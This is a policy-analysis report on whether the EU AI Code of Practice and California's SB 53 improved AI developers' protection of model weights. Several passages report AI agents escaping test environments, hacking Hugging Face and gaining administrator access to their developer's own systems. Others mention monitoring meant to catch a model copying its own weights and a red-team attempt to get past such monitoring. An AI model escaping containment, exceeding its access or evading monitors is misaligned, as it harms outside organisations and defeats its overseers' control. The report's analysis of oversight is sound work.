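The METR exercise is the most useful because an outsider tried to get past a working monitoring system. The attacks exposed several new weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed some of them. The monitoring could help catch an AI model trying to copy its own weights, but the exercise did not test whether a person could steal them.

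Anthropic's roadmap once had a goal called "world-class internal red-teaming", which concerned its biological weapons filters. In October, Anthropic reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons with its bounties. That is an achievement in preventing misuse, but it has no bearing on how well the company protects its model weights from theft.

In October 2024, Anthropic planned to have outside experts simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders. Even a published summary of such an exercise would be much better evidence than a certificate if it included the attackers' budget and how close they came to the weights.

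Anthropic's Risk Reports describe its weight security, so an outside reviewer of those reports could also examine it. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review of any Risk Report. METR's May review covered only the section on automated research.

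## Have regulators or watchdogs held any developer to its security promises?

No known case is about whether a developer protected its weights from thieves. A watchdog group has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, over missing safeguards and missing risk ratings. In November 2026 California's Attorney General sued OpenAI after its AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. One allegation in that suit is closely related to weight security. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Office has examined any company's weight security since it gained enforcement powers in August.

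Enforcement matters because a legal duty does not protect model weights by itself. A company may obey because it fears a fine or a damaging public accusation. Employees can also use the law to argue for better security. A security engineer who wants money for better encryption, for example, can point out that the company has published a promise to encrypt its weights and is liable if it breaks that promise. The public would not see this kind of influence, even if it worked well.

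### How much a fine would hurt

SB 53 sets the same maximum fine for every company, while the AI Act's maximum rises with a company's turnover. The table compares the two maximums for three hypothetical companies, assuming one euro equals one dollar.

| Yearly revenue | SB 53 maximum, per violation | Time needed to earn that amount | AI Act maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million (0.2% of revenue) | 17.5 hours | $15 million |
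| $10 billion | $1 million (0.01%) | 53 minutes | $300 million |
| $50 billion | $1 million (0.002%) | 11 minutes | $1.5 billion |

The European maximum comes to about 11 days of revenue for all three companies.

Suppose the $10 billion company could fix a weakness in its weight security for $5 million. It thinks that if it didn't, there would be a 10% chance that a regulator would find out and impose the maximum fine. The expected fine would be $100,000 in California and $30 million in the EU. A company that cared only about fines would fix the weakness because of the EU law, and California's law wouldn't affect its decision.

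Actual fines would often be below the maximum, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether leaving a server unencrypted for a year counts as one violation or many. The chance of discovery matters as much as the size of the fine, and that chance is probably low for violations involving weight security.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, soon alleged that the release violated SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

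According to the Midas Project, the framework required special safeguards to stop a model with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the framework calls for these safeguards only when a model can also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. It has no definitive test for this kind of autonomy and relies on proxies. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

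The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and there is no known official outcome.

The allegation concerned safeguards on how a model behaves, which would not stop someone from copying its weights. Still, the dispute suggests that a promise to secure weights would be hard to enforce. Both sides could read the framework and the model's safety report, yet they disagreed about what OpenAI had to do. Outsiders also can't see what a company has done to secure its weights.

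### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. This time it based the accusation on the Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, in which OpenAI promises to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control.

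OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them. It instead assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

This accusation is easier to check, because anyone can look for a missing rating. It is about risk assessment, but it could indirectly affect weight security. OpenAI commits to different measures at different tiers, so without the ratings outsiders can't tell which ones a model is supposed to have.

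In both cases the Midas Project compared one published document with another. A watchdog can't enter a data centre to check how a company stores its encryption keys, so promises about paperwork are much easier for outsiders to enforce than promises about security controls.

### California's lawsuit over escaped agents

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. OpenAI maintains that it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it.

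California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The act also would not require developers to report a quiet theft of weights.

After the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

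California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office also said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Around the same time, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

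Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, seeking money and a court order to stop the risky testing (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He later wrote that OpenAI had "failed to keep its models secure" (The News International, 2026, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*). He was referring to OpenAI's failure to contain its agents, not to a failure to protect its weights.

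Two of the state's claims have some bearing on weights. The first is that OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. If those systems controlled access to weights, an agent might have been able to copy them, which the Code treats as an insider threat. In its opening summary of the case, the state doesn't make that claim or mention any theft of weights.

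The second claim is that OpenAI broke its own policies and misled the public about how secure its test environments were. In its May framework, OpenAI listed isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections among its protections against insiders. If the July agents were running in one of these, the control failed. The published statement could still be true, because OpenAI wrote only that the environments restrict connections "by default".

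No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It does not cite SB 53, though the state could still invoke it, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other laws. Bonta's choice suggests that California could already act against a company for misleading claims about its safeguards before SB 53. If so, the new act adds less legal pressure than its text alone suggests.

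### What the supervising agencies do

Bonta's office is building its own expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Some of its AI work is unrelated to security, such as its January 2026 order that xAI stop the creation of sexual deepfakes (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

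California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and large frontier developers must also send it assessments of the risks from their own use of their models. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). An assessment could cover the risk that a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. Companies file the assessments privately, so outsiders can't tell whether any cover this risk or whether the office has followed up.

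The EU's AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which the Code's signatories set up so that they would all apply the Code consistently. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, but the safety and security chapter matters to only a few of them. The taskforce could help with weight security by settling, for example, when a company has to count foreign states among its "other expected threat actors". But that would not establish whether companies follow the Code, and the Commission's short description of the taskforce mentions neither inspections nor weights.

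The Office is better placed than California to supervise weight security, because it receives the signatories' own descriptions of their measures. It could question a company about a weak control and get the company to fix it without publishing anything.

### Can California verify compliance?

ARI, an American advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the act has no systematic way to verify whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement has to start with a news report, a tip from an employee or the Attorney General's own suspicion. ARI expects this to catch only fairly egregious cases. It also objects that the act sets no minimum standard and lets companies drop commitments easily.

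The events of 2026 mostly support ARI. The Midas Project based its accusations on public documents, and the state sued after an attack that another company had noticed. Even a subpoena may not reveal much. The state alleges that OpenAI answered one with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

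Supporters of the act can reply that it still gives promises more force than before. ARI itself accepts that companies are now legally accountable for their commitments. OpenAI also took some legal risk when it told journalists it was confident in its compliance, because the act has a rule on false statements.

Whistleblower protection could do more for weight security, because employees can see problems that outsiders can't. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the act, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer who reported unencrypted weights would have a good claim to that protection, but a researcher on another team who reported the same problem might not. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

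*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends the act as a first step. Under the act, companies design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies can then verify their claims. But the report also concedes much of ARI's criticism, concluding that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

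The reply to ARI is most convincing when a promise is precise. One employee with access to the right server can show that a company isn't encrypting its weights in storage as it published that it does, but would have trouble identifying a violation to report if the company had published only that its security is appropriate. SB 53 therefore does the most to strengthen precise promises, which its liability rules discourage companies from making.

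### What silence can mean

The lack of a known case about weight security has at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Reason to believe it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are complying fully | Many of their promises are loose and easy to keep | Anthropic has disclosed gaps in its monitoring, though these did not necessarily break a legal promise |
| Nobody has detected a breach | Outsiders can't inspect the controls, and a thief may leave no sign | Some employees can report violations with legal protection |
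| Regulators are supervising in private | The AI Office receives confidential security descriptions | Bonta publicised his investigation of OpenAI |
| Nobody is checking | SB 53 requires no routine inspections, and the AI Office could not impose fines until August 2026 | Bonta's office says it is monitoring the industry |

The absence of cases may have different explanations in Europe and California. Private supervision is more plausible in Europe, where the AI Office has documents to work from. In California, an undetected breach seems more likely than a secret investigation, because the state would first need a reason to open one. A law that deterred every breach would also produce no cases, so their absence is weak evidence of how well developers protect their weights.

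## What besides the law could explain the changes?

Developers had at least four other reasons to strengthen their security after August 2025: more capable models, the commercial value of the weights, security incidents and pressure from the US government. These reasons explain the best-documented changes in actual controls better than the laws do. They explain much less of the new wording in published frameworks, because OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic tied their frameworks to the Code or SB 53 and took some vocabulary from them.

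Dates alone cannot separate the causes, because in the summer of 2026 nearly all of them arrived within weeks of each other.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on AI security | Federal |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires export licences for Anthropic's newest models | Federal |
| July | OpenAI's models break into outside systems | Incident |
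| 2 August | The European Commission gains the power to fine developers | Legal duty |
| 4 August | Leading developers agree to a voluntary federal review of new models | Federal |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that an unreleased model, Astra, may have critical hacking abilities | Capability |

On 18 August OpenAI announced much tighter security for its research systems. From the timing alone, the change could be a response to the incident, Astra, the EU or the US government.

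### Stricter rules for more capable models

Many voluntary safety policies call for stronger security once a model passes a threshold of dangerous ability. A company with such a policy may tighten its security because of a test result, even if no law has changed. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 before either legal duty applied.

OpenAI's model Astra is a more recent case. In its voluntary Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had committed to pause development if a model reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company now requires its strictest security for all work on Astra and for other work related to hacking. The company also monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools, but requires this for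 somewhat less capable models only during training and testing. A significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold on 18 August because staff had not yet moved them to more secure systems.

If capability triggers are the main cause, the strictest measures should apply to the most capable models rather than to every model the law covers. Those measures should start soon after a worrying test result, regardless of legal deadlines. Companies whose policies lack firm thresholds should change their security less. OpenAI's treatment of Astra fits the first two predictions well.

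The laws and the triggers overlap as causes, though. The Code requires signatories to describe the security they would need at each tier of risk, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. A test result can therefore trigger a measure that the company would also get into legal trouble for skipping. In Astra's case, SB 53 seems unlikely to have added legal pressure to pause, because OpenAI's promise to do so was in the Preparedness Framework, and since May the company had used a different document to comply with the law.

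### The commercial value of weights

A developer has good financial reason to guard its weights even if no law requires it. OpenAI was reportedly seeking private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If a theft of its weights cut that valuation by 1%, its owners would lose about $14 billion. The AI Act's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue is about a ninth of that loss.

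The actual loss could be much smaller. A stolen model goes out of date as developers release better ones, and a foreign intelligence service would probably not sell it to OpenAI's customers. But a loss far below 1% could still be as strong a reason as the fine to spend money on security.

A company acting on commercial motives should protect against whatever hurts it, including threats the law does not cover. SB 53's clause on weights does not cover distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, but xAI's August 2025 framework addressed it alongside weight theft. The two are similar problems for a company worried about competitors.

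Companies also seem to have obtained the certificates cited in their new frameworks partly for commercial reasons. Business customers commonly ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate before they trust it with their data. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires either one. OpenAI also cites cloud and privacy standards, which matter a lot to customers but are less relevant to preventing weight theft. Companies may well have wanted all of these certificates for sales before they were useful for legal compliance.

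Companies that plan to sell shares to the public face another pressure, because they have to tell investors about their major risks and can be sued if they mislead them. According to Basu, Anthropic warned in a leaked prospectus in September 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning concerns the technology as a whole, not theft. If this pressure affects what companies say about security, those preparing to sell shares should make more careful statements around the time they file. That change would also be an effect of law, specifically securities law.

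Commercial motives can weaken security too. A company in a close race loses time when researchers must wait for permission to use a model, and it does not pay for most of the harm a thief might do to others.

### OpenAI's response to the July incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into other organisations' systems. The company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way of running code, then checked the other tasks one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

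In its August announcement, OpenAI described several lasting changes:

- Programs that run code written by a model now need stronger isolation from everything else.
- New network barriers are meant to hold even if an attacker takes over one program or supporting service.
- Engineers removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent access privileges.
- Automated monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for the company's more capable models. If staff cannot rule out a serious alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

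OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

The announcement does not mention weights, but some of these changes probably help protect them. A model trying to copy itself out of the company would have to get past the same network barriers, and so would an intruder who had taken over a research program. The changes are some of the best public evidence that a developer other than Anthropic strengthened relevant controls during 2026.

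OpenAI's changes are also weak evidence that compliance documents improve security. Its May framework already listed isolated environments as a protection, but less than three months later the company decided that its research needed stronger isolation. OpenAI attributes that decision to the incident and the early evidence about Astra, and does not mention any law.

OpenAI's own account does not clearly separate those two causes. According to Forlini, the company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the attack on Hugging Face had made the work more urgent. The threat of European fines might also have contributed. The Commission's powers began 16 days before the announcement, and Appendix 4 of the Code includes isolated environments for running models.

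If an incident caused the changes, they should be sudden and costly, aimed at whatever went wrong, and concentrated at the company where it happened. OpenAI's changes mostly fit this pattern. They address models getting out of research systems and do not include background checks or better protection for buildings, which a company working through Appendix 4 would also have to consider.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

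On 21 August, three days after announcing the changes, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the act to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

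OpenAI had just said that it was already doing much of this. If California agreed to the request, OpenAI could comply without changing much, and anyone who later found it complying might wrongly credit the law. OpenAI's competitors might have to change more. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports one expert's view that the request might help OpenAI keep its lead, since a large company can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than a smaller rival. OpenAI may also sincerely think the rules would make AI safer.

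OpenAI made a similar proposal for the whole country in June. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the company wants Congress to adopt the requirements that SB 53 shares with the New York and Illinois laws, and then to override state rules on the same risks. Developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year. Khan notes that the auditor would check whether a company follows its own framework, but not whether its public reports are complete or its redactions justified.

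When lawmakers write existing practice into law, the law resembles what some companies already do, even if it has not yet changed anything at those companies. This could explain some of the resemblance between Anthropic's earlier controls and the Code.

### Federal orders and export controls

The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), made it federal policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". It does not tell developers how to secure their weights, and it rules out using its provisions on frontier models to create a mandatory licence for new ones. It directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. That access is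 subject to cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting in early August, but the government did not release it. A month later, advocates were still asking the president to publish it (ARI 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). If the framework contains security terms for developers, it could lead to changes that outsiders would attribute to the Code, which had become enforceable two days before the meeting.

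The export controls were much more forceful. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to obtain a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (carried in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic took both models offline for everyone on the day of the order.

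Export control experts questioned whether Lutnick had the authority, because customers use these models remotely and the export rules do not cover remote access. Two weeks later, he let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, and Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he later withdrew the controls on both models.

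Losing its best products for two weeks very probably cost Anthropic far more than SB 53's $1 million maximum fine. That would give the company a strong incentive to satisfy federal officials about who could reach its models. But the dispute began with a way for users to get around one of Fable 5's safeguards, not with a theft. Any changes it caused would also be mainly at Anthropic from June onwards, especially in access for foreign staff and customers. Anthropic's public list of its main weight controls was the same in August as in February, so it shows no such changes.

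Federal purchasing may have had a less visible influence. xAI's June framework borrowed from the Code but also cited NIST 800-171, the US standard for government contractors, which the Code does not require. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to adopt that standard regardless of the Code, so both the Code and federal purchasing could have shaped xAI's framework.

### The White House Accord

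On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and oversight by a board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

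The deadlines were set on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have not agreed when the auditors must finish.

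The Accord's provision on controls covers models' capabilities and alignment, and requires companies to prevent their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The provision does not mention the theft of weights. An auditor examining how a company contains its models might look at some of the systems that also protect the weights, but could finish the audit without testing whether a thief could copy them.

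The Accord came too late to explain any of the frameworks published between December 2025 and June 2026. It could easily make later changes harder to attribute, since six companies are due to hire auditors just before New York's and Illinois' laws start to take effect. Amazon and Microsoft signed the Code but not the Accord, so the Accord would not explain any new auditors there.

### What developers say caused the changes

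Developers tend to cite the law when explaining their documents but give other reasons for their security controls. OpenAI and xAI name the laws in their frameworks. OpenAI attributed its August changes to the incident and Astra, and Anthropic said it moved to ASL-3 because of what its model might be able to do.

Anthropic has gone further and described both laws as following its own practice. In July 2025, announcing its intention to sign the Code, it wrote that the frameworks the Code requires "build upon" its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also argued for flexible rules, citing its recent update to the list of attackers that ASL-3 covers. Anthropic called the update a clarification, though it removed many insiders from that list. That December, Anthropic described SB 53 as formalising practices that responsible developers already followed.

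This is believable for Anthropic, because many of its controls predate the laws. Still, these accounts are weak evidence about causes. Saying that it was already doing what the law requires makes a company look responsible and supports an argument for light regulation. Few companies would announce that they started encrypting their weights only because the Code required it, since they would be admitting that the weights had been poorly protected until then.

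### Law as a floor against retreat

Anthropic also wrote that SB 53 stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models become more capable "or as competition intensifies". If that is right, the law can improve security without producing any visible change.

Suppose a developer requires two employees to approve every export of weights, and in January it includes this rule in its SB 53 framework. By June the rule is delaying a release, and managers would drop it if not for the act. They keep it because they would otherwise have to publish a new framework and justify the change, or risk a penalty for breaking the old one. The act has therefore kept the weights harder to steal, but someone who compared the developer's rules in January and December would see no change and might conclude that the act had no effect.

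OpenAI faces pressure to cut back measures such as its new monitoring, which uses computing power it could otherwise spend on research. It wrote in its June proposal that it expects AI-assisted research to increase competition among developers and nations. The temptation to cut back will probably grow as memories of the July incident fade.

SB 53 requires developers to follow the framework they publish under the act, but this duty covers only the commitments in that framework. It did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its promise about state attackers in February 2026, because the promise was in its voluntary policy. OpenAI announced its August controls in a blog post and said it would add them to its Preparedness Framework. The duty would not oblige OpenAI to keep those controls unless it also writes them into the framework it uses for SB 53.

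The Code sets a firmer, fixed minimum. A signatory cannot lower the minimum attacker it must defend against, or the objectives in Appendix 4, by publishing a new policy. But a company well above that minimum could weaken its security a lot and still meet it.

No developer is yet publicly known to have wanted to weaken a control on its weights but kept it because of the law. Anthropic's unchanged list of controls could mean that the law stopped the company from dropping any, but it would have published the same list if it had never considered dropping one.

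## How can the law's effect be separated from the other causes?

Researchers could try to isolate the effect of the Code and SB 53 by checking whether changes cluster around legal deadlines, comparing developers the laws cover with developers they don't, looking for legal terms in company texts, or comparing a company's compliance document with its voluntary policy. These methods, applied to the public evidence, show fairly clearly that the laws changed what developers write. They show much less about whether the laws changed how hard the weights are to steal, mainly because developers date their documents but rarely say when they introduced a control.

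Each method needs an estimate of what developers would have done without the law. The leading developers would probably have done much the same, because lawmakers partly copied existing practice. SB 53's findings, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules and cases, state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's survey of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, reports that the most ambitious state bills failed while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law.

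A law like that should have the largest effect on companies that were furthest from meeting its requirements. xAI fits this pattern. Its August 2025 framework scored 0% for security in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, and xAI has since added a list of attackers, three named controls and two outside standards.

### Timing around legal deadlines

A change caused by a law should come shortly before the law applies or fines become possible. Several documents fit this pattern. xAI replaced its framework two days before SB 53 took effect. If xAI had been equally likely to publish that revision on any of the 314 days between its August 2025 and June 2026 versions, the chance of its falling in the last week before the act applied would have been about 2%. Anthropic published its compliance framework in the same month as xAI's revision. OpenAI's framework fits less well, since it came out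 almost five months after SB 53 took effect, though nine weeks before EU fines became possible.

The timing of security controls is weaker evidence of the law's effect. Anthropic activated ASL-3 before any legal duty applied. OpenAI made its August 2026 changes soon after the Hugging Face attack, the start of EU enforcement and the Astra finding, so the timing can't separate the effects of those events.

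Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, faced the same problem when he studied whether a 2002 California law on data breaches led companies to update their web server software. In July 2002, two months before the governor signed the law, the announcement of a serious bug in the popular Apache software prompted many companies to update at once. He therefore used only data from after the announcement. An AI researcher who excluded all data from around the July 2026 incident would also exclude the start of EU enforcement.

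Early preparation for the laws further weakens a timing test. Developers' announcements can also be a poor guide to when a policy changed, so the test should use the policy texts. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares every public version of twelve developers' frameworks with the developers' accounts of each revision, to measure how many material changes a reader could identify from those accounts.

### Difference-in-differences

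Economists often measure a law's effect by comparing those it covers with those it doesn't. The standard method is called difference-in-differences, and Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, explains it in its simplest form. The researcher measures both groups before and after the law, calculates how much each group changed, and subtracts one change from the other:

Effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

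Suppose the security scores of developers covered by the law rose from 50 to 70 out of 100, while those of uncovered developers rose from 40 to 52. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the law's estimated effect would be 20 points. Difference-in-differences subtracts the 12 points that uncovered developers gained without the law, which leaves an estimate of 8.

Comparing changes at developers the law covers with changes at those it doesn't isolates the law's effect only if two assumptions hold. The first is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, which researchers call parallel trends. The second is that the law doesn't affect the uncovered group. Both assumptions are doubtful for weight security, and there are other problems.

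**There are very few companies to compare.** Murciano-Goroff had data on 213,810 companies. Here there are five leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta), and only Meta has not signed the Code's security chapter. If Meta improved least, that would prove little, because it would have a one in five chance of coming last even if the Code had no effect. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce no more than one time in twenty.

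**The record from before the Code's duties began is short.** According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them during that year. Most of these companies therefore have at most seven months of published policy from before the duties began, which is too little to check whether their trends were parallel.

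The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 cover largely the same companies, so a security change made in early 2026 could be a late response to the EU's Code of Practice, a response to SB 53 or preparation for EU fines.

**The laws affect uncovered companies too.** If an uncovered developer copies a competitor's compliance framework or benefits from security improvements at a shared cloud provider, its security may rise because of the law. In the example above, if 5 of the uncovered group's 12 points came from copying, the law's real effect on covered developers would be 13 points, and the method would understate it.

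Spillover can also make a law look better than it is. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) studied whether the retailer Home Depot lost sales after disclosing a data breach in 2014. They could not use its rival Lowe's for comparison because customers who left Home Depot would probably have gone there, raising Lowe's sales. Thieves might similarly move to another developer if a law led the first to improve its security. Comparing thefts at the two developers would then count both the drop at the first and the rise at the second as benefits of the law.

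### Possible comparison groups

Comparing Meta, which did not sign the Code, with the companies that did would show only what the Code adds, because Article 55 and very probably SB 53 still apply to Meta. Meta has also made the weights of many models public, so it has had less reason to guard them. The comparison is more useful for studying how companies word their frameworks. The legal language in Meta's April 2026 framework resembles SB 53, whereas OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all use terms from the Code. We would expect this if each company wrote for the rules that applied to it, although one company is too few to establish a pattern.

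Comparing companies on either side of SB 53's revenue threshold is unlikely to isolate the law's effect. A company with revenue of $510 million faces SB 53's main duties, while a similar company with $490 million does not. But training a model with more than 10^26 operations is so expensive that few companies below the threshold can have done it. Any that sold such a model in Europe would still have to protect it, because the AI Act's security duties have no revenue threshold.

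Companies with less capable models are easier to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a 2024 framework from NAVER Cloud, part of the South Korean company Naver. Naver scored 0% for security in late 2025, so any later improvement would be easy to see. But fewer thieves want a weaker model, so if Naver's security improved more slowly than OpenAI's, the difference in the value of their weights could explain it.

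Chinese developers make the worst comparison group. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still had no public safety framework in June 2026, while the American companies had expanded theirs. This gap is weak evidence of the law's effect because the two groups differ in so many other ways. The Chinese companies answer to another government. They also publish the weights of many of their models, and a company has no reason to encrypt weights against theft if anyone can download them. The AI Act can also apply to the Chinese companies if they offer models in Europe.

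Murciano-Goroff got a much better comparison group by choosing local businesses, such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes. A florist in Ohio has few Californian customers, so it had little reason to react to a Californian law. He also left out the three states that border California. Frontier AI has no similar comparison group, because leading developers sell to customers around the world.

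### Tracing legal terms into company texts

A distinctive legal term in a company's policy is evidence that the law influenced the text. The evidence is strongest if the term appeared in the law first, the company had not used it before, and no other source is likely. The order matters because companies' ideas also end up in laws. Two-party control was in Anthropic's plans before the Code's first draft, so its presence in a later document is little evidence of the Code's influence.

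The term "Security Goal" does well on these checks. It appears in the final Code, published in July 2025. xAI's August framework did not use it, but xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) does, alongside a list of attackers close to the Code's. xAI credits the Code in two footnotes about categories of risk but not in the security passage, so a search for citations alone would miss the borrowing.

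The rest of xAI's security section allows another check, a placebo test, which looks for changes in something the law should not have affected. Distillation is suitable because neither SB 53's clause on weights nor the Code's rules on protecting them are aimed at it. A long sentence on distillation in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) appears word for word in the June 2026 version, although xAI rewrote the passage on theft around it. This suggests that xAI was responding to the Code's requirements, because a general overhaul of its security policy would probably have changed the sentence on distillation too.

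### What the words "Security Goal" can prove

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief in light of new evidence, shows how far this evidence goes. The calculation needs a starting belief and an estimate of how likely the evidence would be under each explanation:

P(explanation given evidence) = P(evidence given explanation) × P(explanation) ÷ P(evidence)

**An illustration with invented probabilities.** Suppose that before reading xAI's June framework, someone thinks it equally likely that the law did or did not shape the text. If the law shaped it, the chance of finding the term "Security Goal" is 0.8. If it did not, the chance is 0.05, since a company could come up with the phrase independently. Finding the term raises the belief that the law shaped the text from 50% to 94%:

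(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.94

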